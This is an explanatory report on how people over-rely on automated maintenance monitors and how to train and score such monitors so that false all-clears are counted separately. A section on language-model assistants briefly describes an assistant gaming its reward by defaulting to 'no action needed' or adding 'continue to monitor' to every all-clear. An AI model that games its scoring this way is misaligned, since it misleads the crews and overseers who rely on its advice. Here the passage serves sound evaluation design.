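If people kept the two responses separate, false alarms would only make them slower to act on warnings, and misses would only make them check more when there was no warning. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range 40 times over 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the student had to report each occurrence.

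One group of students had no aid. The others had an aid that gave spoken alerts and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials. A higher detection score in the table means that students were better at telling failures from normal readings.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
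| Failures the aid caught, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in the other 40 trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Seconds to report a failure the aid caught | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Detection score over all trials | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The aid's failures to warn affected only reliance, meaning students' trust in its silence. Students whose aid was prone to these misses acted on its warnings as fast as those with a perfect aid, but they steered worse while it was silent, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

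False alarms affected both compliance with warnings and reliance on the aid's silence. Students whose aid raised false alarms took about four times as long to act on a correct warning as students with a perfect aid. They also steered badly while the aid was silent, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures (a difference that could be chance) and no more than 131 for the other two groups. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during silence. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Other experiments have found that misses weaken compliance too, though less than they weaken reliance.

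Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. That may be true of performance in their laboratory, where a student saw a red screen after a missed failure and perhaps lost part of a bonus. But it would be a poor reason to tolerate more missed failures in a rotor gearbox.

In one experiment, students caught about 95% of the failures their aid missed, but this may not hold for maintenance crews. The students knew in advance that the aid was prone to misses, it missed 32 of 40 failures, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. A crew whose monitor misses one failing part in ten may go for years without seeing a miss, and nobody tells them when they have passed a faulty part.

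### When misses are less frequent

People who have other tasks to do check an automated aid much less well when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated system meant to detect engine faults. For some volunteers, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers detected 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Other volunteers, who had only the engine system to watch, detected the missed faults very well in both conditions.

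Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to maintenance conditions by including only one failure in a half-hour session. People were less likely to notice the failure when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning. The session was still far shorter than the months over which a technician might receive all-clears for the same pump.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who monitored a simulated flight with and without an aid that flagged events. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the other instruments were always right, according to the review *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events.

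Students with the aid did better than students without it when the aid worked, so its overall effect depends on how often it misses events. If the aid misses a fraction *m* of events, and people act on every event it flags and 59% of those it misses, they respond to 1 − 0.41*m* of all events. That is better than the 97% response rate without the aid only if *m* is below about 7%.

The students without the aid did unusually well because their instruments showed every event clearly. Suppose instead that a track inspector finds 60% of faults without a machine and 30% of the faults that a machine has missed. Using the machine then increases the total found unless it misses more than about 57% of faults. A monitor could therefore make the line safer even if people check less after an all-clear. The reduced checking matters most to someone who has assumed that the inspector will still find 60%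 of the faults the machine misses.

### Clinicians and pilots

Experienced professionals also rely on a machine when it reports nothing wrong. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied staff at UK breast-screening centres. The staff read mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and decided whom to recall for further tests. Twenty readers had printouts on which software had marked suspicious areas, and another 19 read the same films without the software.

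The researchers chose cases in which the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, by marking either the wrong place or nothing. For the cancers where it had marked nothing, readers with the software recalled the patient 21% of the time, compared with 46% for the same patients when readers didn't have it.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They added the group without the software only after the group with it had done unexpectedly badly, to find out whether the cases were difficult. But a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the result, because 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, the most highly qualified kind of reader, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

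The software marked something on about 73% of the healthy cases, so a printout with no marks was unusual and may have been more persuasive for that reason. The readers with the software had also used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about three cancers in ten. In the new set it missed two in three, so trusting an unmarked printout, which had worked fairly well before, now failed more often. The 21% applies to cancers the software missed, and these would be less common in a clinic than in the experiment.

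A similar loss on the railways would greatly weaken the second check. In an earlier example, a machine and an inspector each missed 10% of faults independently, so together they missed 1%. If a clean machine result reduced the share of missed faults that the inspector found by the same proportion as in the mammogram study, the inspector would find about 41% of them instead of 90%. Together they would then miss about 6% of all faults, which is still better than the 10% the machine would miss alone.

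Wrong advice can mislead pilots too. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots had an aid that told them whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. When the aid was right, they made more correct decisions than they did without it, but when it was wrong, they made fewer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain that the pilots who made wrong decisions had mostly followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

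Adding a second mechanic may not solve the problem, because someone who sees the same green light as the first mechanic isn't an independent check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review of the experiments, reports that automated advice can bias teams as well as individuals.

### Looking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people who follow a wrong result have failed to look at the evidence. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups of 14 had an aid that gave a diagnosis, and in two of those groups it also recommended actions or carried them out.

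The students could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the software recorded which ones they opened. They opened about 93% of the readings they needed. They checked slightly less often when the check was complicated, especially in the group whose aid carried out the repair.

After a long run of correct diagnoses, the diagnostic aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong.

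Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues think the second group looked at the numbers without taking them in.

The aid in this experiment gave a wrong diagnosis rather than an all-clear, but the result is directly relevant to scheduled inspections. An inspector who expects to find nothing could examine every tie on the list and still pass a rotten one. The railroad's records would list the inspection as completed, so counting inspections can't show whether inspectors have become less attentive.

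Relying on automation can also weaken the skills people need when they have to take over. At the end of the experiment, all the students worked without an aid again. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the system stable than they had been at the start, while the other groups had improved. The first group's ability to diagnose faults did not decline. This evidence of skill loss is weak, but it matters to the middle position, which brings back inspections when results get worse. An inspector who has walked a line half as often may be worse at judging its condition when the second weekly inspection returns.

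### Sensible reliance or complacency

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Some researchers object that people use the word too freely. Alberdi and colleagues cite Moray's argument that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that people often know an aid is imperfect but rely on it to save their attention for other work.

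The opening example supports this view. If inspecting a part takes an hour, a crew that inspected all 9,782 parts with an all-clear would spend about 4,900 hours for each failing part it found. Inspecting the 218 parts with warnings would take about 12 hours for each failing part. A mechanic who inspected only the parts with warnings would be using the time well, even though two of the other parts would fail.

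We could call that mechanic complacent only if we knew that the false omission rate was high enough, or the consequences of a failure serious enough, to justify more checks. But employers have seldom measured that rate for critical parts, so a mechanic can't be expected to match checking to it.

But sensible allocation of attention doesn't explain all the results. In the 1993 experiment, the systems with constant and varying reliability caught the same share of faults on average, about 72%. Yet people detected 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, and only 33% when it was constant. It may be reasonable to watch an erratic system more closely, but a system that steadily misses 7 of every 16 faults also needs close watching.

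*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments in which people could choose whether to let an automated system do part of a task. In one experiment, a third of the pilots went on using the system for as long as it was failing. In another, by Prinzel and colleagues, 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, and those who scored high on a complacency scale were worse at noticing failures. Attitude seems to have some effect, although a questionnaire given to students is weak evidence about experienced mechanics.

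People can also miss a fault without trusting the monitor. The readers in the mammogram study reported some distrust of the software. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the readers may have raised their standard for what counted as suspicious. A reader working alone might recall a patient with a doubtful spot to be safe. With the software available, the reader might wait to see whether it marked the spot, and recall the patient only if it did.

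People also check less when they lack time. The 2010 review found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which fits the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Gawron also reports an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failing to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason for that failure was distraction by another task. Telling a busy inspector to trust the machine less would do little about these competing tasks.

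### False alarms and trust

False alarms take up time that people could spend on other checks. At East Palestine, the analyst missed a correct alert while other trains also had alarms. People also learn from false alarms that a warning probably means nothing, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

The effect can leave more failing parts in service than the monitor's own misses do. In the opening example, the monitor missed 2 failing parts. If the crew grew so tired of false alarms that it ignored one warning in five at random, it would leave three or four more failing parts in service. The monitor would have flagged those parts correctly, so none of them would have received a false all-clear.

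The laboratory evidence may understate the problem. In the Dixon experiment, more than half of the alerts were correct even from the aid prone to false alarms, and students still took four times as long to act on them. In the opening example, only about 8% of warnings are correct.

False alarms might also have a small benefit, because students who heard many of them kept a closer watch when no alarm sounded. But those students had only one gauge to check, on the same screen as their other task. A mechanic who has spent the day opening healthy gearboxes because of false alarms has less time to look at the machines that gave no warning.

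In October 2026, Aviation Week reported that aircraft maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Raising the warning threshold would reduce false alarms but make the monitor's all-clears less reliable, and crews might trust the monitor more at the same time. A better sensor, or a second measurement that confirms the first, could reduce false alarms without making all-clears less reliable.

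### Training people to expect failures

According to the 2010 review, simple practice can't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automated advice from biasing people. Practice with a monitor that always works may make complacency worse, because each correct all-clear gives the mechanic another reason to rely on the monitor.

Letting people see the system fail is more promising. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a similar life-support simulation, in which people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In their own second experiment, a failure affected people more than a run of correct results did.

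A maintenance school could apply this by giving trainees a machine that has a known fault but that the monitor reports as healthy. The exercise should lead them to check more often, but it might not help those who look at the right readings without taking them in. Those trainees might need practice in comparing each reading with what a healthy machine would show, and the instructor should grade what trainees noticed in the readings as well as which ones they opened.

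The effect may also fade. A mechanic who saw one failure in training and then ten years of correct all-clears would have good reason to think the training example was out of date.

### Judging before seeing the result

Another remedy is to have people reach their own conclusion first. The mammogram study is a reason for caution. The researchers told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but readers with the software still did much worse on the cancers it left unmarked. They did not have to record a first decision, though, so some may not have followed the instruction fully.

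A stricter rule would require readers to record a decision before seeing the software's result. Alberdi and colleagues warn that even this may fail. Recording two decisions takes longer, and people short of time search less thoroughly. Readers who know they will see the software's marks may also rely on the software for doubtful cases.

Railways could go further by never showing the machine's results to the inspector who examines the line, and having someone else verify the machine's list of defects. This should keep the two checks more independent, although the inspector would still know that a machine had been over the track.

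Undirected inspection conflicts with the railroads' plan to send inspectors where the machine has found early signs of trouble. A directed inspection finds more faults per hour of work if those signs are reliable, while an undirected one has a better chance of finding faults the machine can't detect. A railroad that inspects twice a week could do one of each, but combining them is harder with only one inspection a week.

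### Changing what the system does

System designers can also leave more of the judgement to people. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on automated systems. When a system did more, people performed better and had a lighter workload while it worked, but they performed worse when it failed. Their performance after a failure suffered most when the system went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

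That evidence suggests that a monitor that reports a vibration level and its trend is safer to work with than one that only recommends deferring the inspection. The life-support experiment doesn't confirm this. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of 14 students whose aid gave only a diagnosis, 7 of 14 whose aid also recommended actions, and 5 of 14 whose aid carried them out. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

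Leaving more to people also adds to their workload, and a heavy workload is one cause of poor checking. A depot with thousands of machines showing no alerts can't have someone interpret every vibration trend. It could have people interpret the trends only for parts whose failure would be dangerous, and rely on the monitor for less critical parts such as fans.

### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This may not hold for mechanics who have done the same job for years, because the students were accountable to an experimenter for only an hour.

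Accountability also requires someone to find out about the mistakes, for instance by opening a random sample of cleared parts.

Holding inspectors responsible for accuracy without giving them enough time for the work is unfair and probably ineffective, and it was probably part of the problem at Joplin. The same applies to legal duties of human oversight, because naming a competent person to check a system doesn't give that person time to do it.

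### Hiding known faults among the all-clears

An operator can also plant known faults among the equipment that the monitor has cleared and see whether inspectors find them. None of the experiments above tested this in maintenance, so its effect there is uncertain, but their results give some reason to expect it to work. Students checked well when misses were frequent and the screen showed them the answer, and people in the 1993 experiment checked better when the system's reliability kept changing.

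Planted faults give inspectors more reason to check parts that have received an all-clear. In the opening example, only about 1 in 4,900 of these parts will fail before the next check. If the operator plants a fault in 1 of every 100, an inspector has about a 1% chance of finding something each time. An inspector who allocates attention sensibly would then look harder, even if nobody complained about complacency.

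The tests also measure how well people check after an all-clear, which inspection records can't show. Suppose inspectors find 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70% (95% confidence interval about 55% to 82%). If the monitor misses 10% of faults and inspectors catch 70% of those, the two together miss about 3%. An operator who assumed inspectors catch 90% would have expected 1%.

This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Inspectors may learn to recognise a planted fault, for example because a bolt is too clean, and the operator can plant only the kinds of fault it already knows about. The operator must also make sure that every planted fault is harmless or is removed before the equipment goes back into service. For a rotor gearbox, it would be safer to hide a recording from a failing gearbox among the recordings from healthy ones that an analyst reviews, or to put a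 damaged gear on an inspection bench, than to plant a fault in an aircraft that will fly.

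## How training and evaluation can count false reassurance separately

People catch only some of the faults a monitor misses, so developers also need monitors that miss fewer. Ordinary training does little to help, because it treats false reassurance and false alarms as equally bad. A developer can add a penalty for false reassurance to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Developers can also leave training unchanged and have the system warn at a lower level of risk. A third option is to cap the miss rate and accept however many false alarms that takes.

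A monitor can avoid any penalty for false reassurance by warning about every part, but then its warnings give the crew no information.

### A heavier penalty in training

The argument for changing the loss is that the model learns from the start which errors are worse and can give up some accuracy elsewhere to avoid them. The best-known example is the NASA prognostics score, which researchers use with the simulated jet engines. *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark based on those engines, gives the formula, in which *d* is the estimated remaining life minus the true remaining life, in cycles. Each engine adds e^(*d*/10) − 1 to the score if the estimate is too long, and e^(−*d*/13) − 1 if it is too short. A lower total is better.

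| Size of error | Estimate too long ("late") | Estimate too short ("early") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cycles | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 50 cycles | 147 | 46 |

The penalty grows much faster than the error. One estimate that is 50 cycles too long adds as much as 23 estimates that are 20 cycles too long. A few engines can therefore make up most of the total, a weakness that *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (2026) points out. Sharma's worst overestimate, 50.3 cycles, would add about 152 to the total.

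The preference for early estimates is milder than the table suggests. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 cycles, which is fairly typical for these engines, it scores best when its estimates are about 4 cycles short on average. About 40% of them would still be too long. The score also doesn't account for the maintenance schedule. Estimating 50 cycles for an engine with 30 left adds the same penalty as estimating 120 for one with 100 left, but if the next shop visit is 40 cycles away, only the first error could make an engine seem able to last until then when it can't.

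A model can't get a good score by treating every engine as about to fail. Estimating zero remaining cycles for an engine with 100 left adds about 2,190 to the penalty.

Researchers often use the score only to compare finished models, but *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) trains a network on it directly. Isolating the effect of an asymmetric loss requires two models that differ only in their loss. Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair in *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*, using the same synthetic machine-tool data as Dhande and colleagues. They report that one loss penalised overestimates of remaining life about six times as heavily as underestimates, and the other about twice as heavily.

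The more cautious network also had the smaller average error, 20.49 against 25.58. This is weak evidence that caution doesn't reduce accuracy, because both networks were poor, explaining only 14% and 10% of the variation in remaining life. When a model fits this badly, lower estimates may reduce the average error simply because many of the true values are low. Both networks also performed poorly on the same machines, so a heavier penalty didn't make up for whatever information was missing from the sensor readings.

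A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and introduce the asymmetry when tuning a model's settings, such as its size and learning rate. In October, Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, compared tuning five kinds of model for accuracy, for the NASA score, and for both together.

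On the simulated engines, the models explained about 89% of the variation whichever aim the researchers used. Tuning for both aims reduced "directional imbalance", the gap between the share of estimates that are too long and the share that are too short, from about 9.1 percentage points to 6.1. Hakyemez and Gökhan conclude that the reduction means fewer unexpected breakdowns, but the measure can't show that, because a model with 53% of its estimates too long has the same imbalance as one with 53% too short. A model whose estimates were all too short would have the worst possible result, 100 points.

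They also used records of real hard drives, which are much harder to predict. On these drives, tuning for the NASA score halved the score but reduced the explained variation from 34% to 22%. The typical error also fell, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in explained variation if every model was tested on the same drives. This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### A lower threshold for warning

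The second approach keeps the penalty out of training. The developer trains a model to give calibrated probabilities, and a separate rule turns each probability into advice. An operator can then use one model for both fans and gearboxes, with a different threshold for each, and can change the weight given to each kind of error without retraining.

Let *p* be the chance that a part will fail, *M* the cost of a missed failure and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An all-clear has an expected cost of *pM*, and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The system should warn when the first is larger, which happens when

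*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Dhande and colleagues estimate that a false alarm costs $500 and a missed failure costs $25,000, which gives a threshold of about 2%. A threshold of 50%, the default in much software, would be right only if the two errors cost the same. The 2% figure leaves out the cost of acting on a correct warning. Dhande and colleagues estimate $5,000 for the planned repair, so missing a failure costs only $20,000 more than catching it, and the threshold rises to 2.4%.

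They tried thresholds from 1% to 99% and kept the one with the lowest total cost on the training machines, rather than calculating thresholds this way. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model, this raised the average number of failures caught from 51 to 54 out of 66, but false alarms rose from 333 to 502 and the total cost went up slightly, from $796,600 to $813,000. Using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, helped far more than changing the threshold, catching about 64 failures with 207 false alarms at a total cost of $481,500.

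### When a missed failure can kill

The $25,000 covers only downtime and repairs. If an operator values a death at $10 million, and every missed failure kills one person, the threshold falls to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. In the opening example, a part with an all-clear had about a 1 in 4,900 chance of failing before the next check. That is about four times the threshold, so the crew would have to inspect every part unless the monitor could identify those with much lower risk. In that case, the arithmetic supports the track workers' union's principle of keeping every scheduled check.

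But most failures don't kill anyone. If one missed failure in 100 causes a death, the average cost of a miss is $125,000 and the threshold is 0.4%, so most of those all-clears would stand. The threshold depends heavily on how often a failure kills, which the monitor can't measure. A fair calculation also includes harm from the inspections. If each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a worker, that adds $100 to the $500 cost of a false alarm.

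Very low thresholds are also hard to check. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 60,000 all-clears without a failure to show that the average risk is below 1 in 20,000. A model trained on a few hundred failures can output 0.004% for a part, but nobody could tell from its training records whether the figure should have been 0.04%.

Many people object to putting any price on a life. A practical objection is that the operator sets the price and saves the money while passengers or workers bear the risk. An operator who wants fewer inspections can get a convenient threshold by leaving deaths out of the calculation or assuming they are very rare.

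Setting a high enough price on missed failures can make flagging every machine cheaper than using a model. On the 2,000 test machines used by Dhande and colleagues, doing nothing would cost $1.65 million and flagging every machine would cost about $1.30 million. The random forest was much cheaper than either, but it missed an average of 2.4 failures. If each miss cost more than about $365,000, flagging every machine would be cheaper than using the random forest at its chosen threshold. Flagging every machine can therefore be justified by the costs, and in that case the operator shouldn't use the monitor to skip inspections.

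### Oversampling rare failures

Some developers change the training data instead, so that failures are no longer rare in it. The most popular method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It creates artificial failure records by taking a real one and moving its readings part of the way towards those of a similar failure.

In *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance*, Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas (2026) tested it on the same machine-tool data. They trained a small neural network twice, first on the original data, in which about 3% of the machines fail, and then on data that SMOTE had balanced to contain as many failing machines as sound ones. Both versions gave a warning when the estimated risk of failure passed 50%.

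| | Original data | With SMOTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures caught | 53% | 83% |
| Warnings that were correct | 80% | 43% |
| Quality of ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Average calibration error, in percentage points | 0.3 | 4.0 |

With SMOTE, the network caught many more failures, but it was no better at ranking machines by risk. SMOTE mainly raised its risk estimates, so more of them passed 50%. A lower threshold on the original network would probably have caught about as many failures.

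The damage to calibration makes the cost rule unreliable, because an average error of 4 percentage points is twice the 2% threshold. A model that learned exactly from data with equal numbers of failing and sound machines would estimate a risk of about 37% for a machine whose true risk is 2%. An operator who applied the 2% threshold to these inflated estimates would warn about machines with a true risk as low as 0.07%.

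When developers leave some healthy machines out of the training data, a standard formula can correct the model's probability estimates. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this formula doesn't work for SMOTE, because the artificial failures it adds also change what a failure looks like to the model. Across its five datasets, the damage increased with the amount of oversampling. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk models, advises against routine rebalancing when doctors need the probabilities, and suggests adjusting the decision threshold instead.

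Oversampling can also hide misses. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Some of the test failures are then blends of failures the model trained on, which makes them easier to recognise, so the measured miss rate is probably too low.

### A cap on the miss rate

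An operator who won't put a price on a life can instead limit how often a monitor misses a fault. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, the user caps the rate of the more serious error and then minimises the other. For example, a monitor could be trained to give as few false alarms as possible while missing no more than 5% of faults. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, argues that this suits medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to price. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) lists machine monitoring among the method's uses.

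Choosing the threshold that misses 5% of the failures on record does not reliably cap misses at 5% in new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets. The true error rate was below 5% in only about half of them, and cross-validation, which tests the threshold on different parts of the data in turn, did no better. Huang shows that the problem gets worse when the same data also determine how the model combines its inputs. In Huang's simulations, classifiers set to catch 95% of cases caught less than 95% of new cases on average.

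The method that Tong and colleagues propose is stricter. For a monitor, it works like this:

1. Set aside some failures that the model did not train on.
2. Have the model estimate the risk for each one, and sort the results.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of these failures it would miss.
4. Work out how likely a count that low, or lower, would be if the true miss rate were exactly at the cap.
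5. Choose the highest threshold for which that probability is no more than 5%.

With 100 held-out failures and a cap of 5%, the threshold can miss at most one. Conformal risk control, which limits only the average miss rate, would allow four. The stricter method needs at least 59 held-out failures for a 5% cap, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

A tight cap on missed cases can cause many false alarms when the rare event is hard to predict. Tong and colleagues give the example of state-led mass killings, with 60 cases among 6,365 records. If users wanted to wrongly flag no more than 40% of the other records, they could realistically cap missed cases at about 20%.

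A monitor that flags everything satisfies any cap on the miss rate, so an operator should never accept a miss rate without the false alarm rate. A vendor can also choose which failures to count. Dhande and colleagues left out random failures, which occur in about 2 of every 1,000 machines and are unrelated to the sensor readings. That is reasonable when comparing models, but a fleet would still have those failures. Counting them would raise the random forest's miss rate from 3.6% to more than 8%, because the model would miss nearly all of them.

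### Planning for the worst outcomes

These penalties apply to one part at a time, but a depot has to decide which machines get its limited maintenance slots. In September 2026, Baranowski and Bauer studied this problem in *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty*, using four simulated machines and six time periods. One planner chose the schedule with the lowest expected cost. The other also gave weight to the average cost in the worst 10% of simulated futures.

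They varied the number of maintenance slots in each period and the uncertainty of the remaining-life estimates. The cautious planner did best with two or three slots and low-to-moderate uncertainty, reducing the cost of the worst futures by 13.4% with almost no rise in expected cost. With three slots, it did this by changing the dates for more than half of the machines. With one slot per period, it had little room to change the schedule.

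At the highest uncertainty, caution made almost no difference. The estimates no longer showed which machine was most urgent, so the planner couldn't identify which one to move forward. A monitor that flags everything creates the same problem, because a crew with two maintenance slots and four urgent warnings still has to guess.

The experiment was small, and the costs were invented. In a similar example in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (May 2026), the two planners chose different dates for only one machine in five, and their costs were nearly equal. Both did far better than schedules based only on the calendar, usage or a remaining-life threshold.

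This kind of planning also gives limited protection against very rare disasters. Averaging over the worst 10% of futures gives a disaster at most ten times its weight in the ordinary average, and deaths get no weight at all if the operator has left them out of the costs.

### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language-model assistants by scoring their answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an assistant gains nothing by saying that it can't tell. Most parts are sound, so its best guess is usually "no action needed". Developers can instead set the scores to penalise a wrong all-clear directly.

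A better scheme would penalize a wrong all-clear more than an abstention. The penalties below use the 50-to-1 ratio between a missed failure and a false alarm. They assume that an abstention leads to a quick check that finds any fault and costs half as much as a false alarm.

| Assistant's advice | Part is faulty | Part is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action needed | 50 | 0 |
| Cannot tell | 0.5 | 0.5 |
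| Act now | 0 | 1 |

To keep its average penalty low, the assistant should give an all-clear only when the risk is below 1%, give a warning only when it is above 50%, and abstain in between. If abstaining carried no penalty, the assistant could abstain every time. It would never have a reason to abstain if the penalty for abstaining were more than about 0.98.

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a scheme on maintenance advice. One foreseeable problem is that if the developer includes faults in half the training cases to give the assistant enough examples of failure, it may learn to predict far too many faults, much as the network trained with SMOTE did.

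Vague wording is another problem. "No immediate action, but continue to monitor" is an all-clear if nobody goes to look. If the scoring gives credit for "continue to monitor", the assistant may learn to add it to every all-clear. The score should depend on whether the advice would send someone to the machine by a stated date.

### What maintenance benchmarks count

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an IBM benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. Its 141 scenarios took 18 months to develop with reliability engineers. Another language model scores each attempt on whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified the result. None of these scores measures the agent's miss rate, which is how often it overlooks a real fault.

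The benchmark rewards abstention in at least one scenario. An operator asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the chiller's power reading was zero for the six days of data before the forecast week. The expected response explains that there isn't enough data. An agent that invents a forecast should lose marks, but the benchmark counts that mistake in the same scores as a badly chosen sensor or an unfinished task.

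*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown to 467 scenarios and that GPT-4 completed 91 of 139, about 65%. GPT-4 is old, and current models may well do much better. But the score doesn't show whether the 48 failures included dangerous all-clears or only badly formatted answers, and a score of 95% would leave the same doubt about the remaining 5%.

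The test by De Silva and colleagues covers only alarms that have already fired, so it can't show how an assistant responds when a fault has triggered no alarm.

False reassurance is hard to count partly because suitable data is scarce. Patel and colleagues examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that included work orders or other operational context. Without such records, evaluators cannot easily tell whether someone later opened the machine and found a fault.

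A benchmark could measure misses by presenting each question in three versions: one with readings from a sound machine, one with readings from the same kind of machine with a known fault, and one without data needed for the answer. An assistant that always wrote "no action needed" would be right only on the first version, and one that always warned would be right only on the second.

### A scorecard

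Any single figure can be gamed, so a buyer should ask for four, each with an interval. The last column shows them for the network that Dale Luche and colleagues trained with SMOTE. After they lowered its warning threshold to 4.4%, the network caught 306 of 339 failures, missed 33 and raised 1,196 false alarms among 9,661 sound machines.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
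| Miss rate at a fixed false-alarm budget | misses as a share of faulty parts | 9.7% (7.0% to 13.4%), with false alarms for 12.4% of sound machines |
| False omission rate | misses as a share of all-clears | 0.39% (0.27% to 0.55%) |
| Warning time | share of failures with a warning early enough to act on | unknown, because the data don't follow machines over time |
| Abstention rate | share of cases with neither a warning nor an all-clear | 0%, because the network always answers |

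The budget prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything. If it may flag only 2% of sound parts, a monitor that picks parts at random will miss about 98% of the faults. The operator should set the budget according to how many inspections the crew can do well, because too many false alarms also reduce trust. In this example, the crew would have to inspect 1,502 machines. At the usual 50% threshold, the same network would flag only about 650, but it would miss about 17% of the failures.

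The 9.7% is probably a little optimistic, because Dale Luche and colleagues calculated it from the same predictions they used to choose a threshold that would catch at least 90% of failures. Testing that threshold on a new set of machines would give a fairer figure.

An evaluation should also report the miss rate separately for each kind of fault. In one test set, a model built by Dhande and colleagues caught every failure caused by overheating, power problems or overstrain, but only 3 of the 7 caused by tool wear. The miss rate for tool wear was therefore 57%, with an interval from about 18% to 90%. That interval is too wide to give a reliable rate, but the four misses are enough reason to keep a scheduled check for tool wear.

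A report of warning times has to include the failures the monitor missed. It also has to show which warnings came too late for the crew to get a spare part, because those count as hits in the miss rate. If a vendor reports the average warning time for hits alone, that average can improve when the monitor misses the failures that develop fastest.

The abstention rate shows whether a monitor is avoiding the hard cases. A monitor that warns about 10 of 20 faulty parts and abstains on the other 10 has given no false all-clear, so its recorded miss rate is zero. If nobody inspects those 10 parts, the operator should count them as misses.
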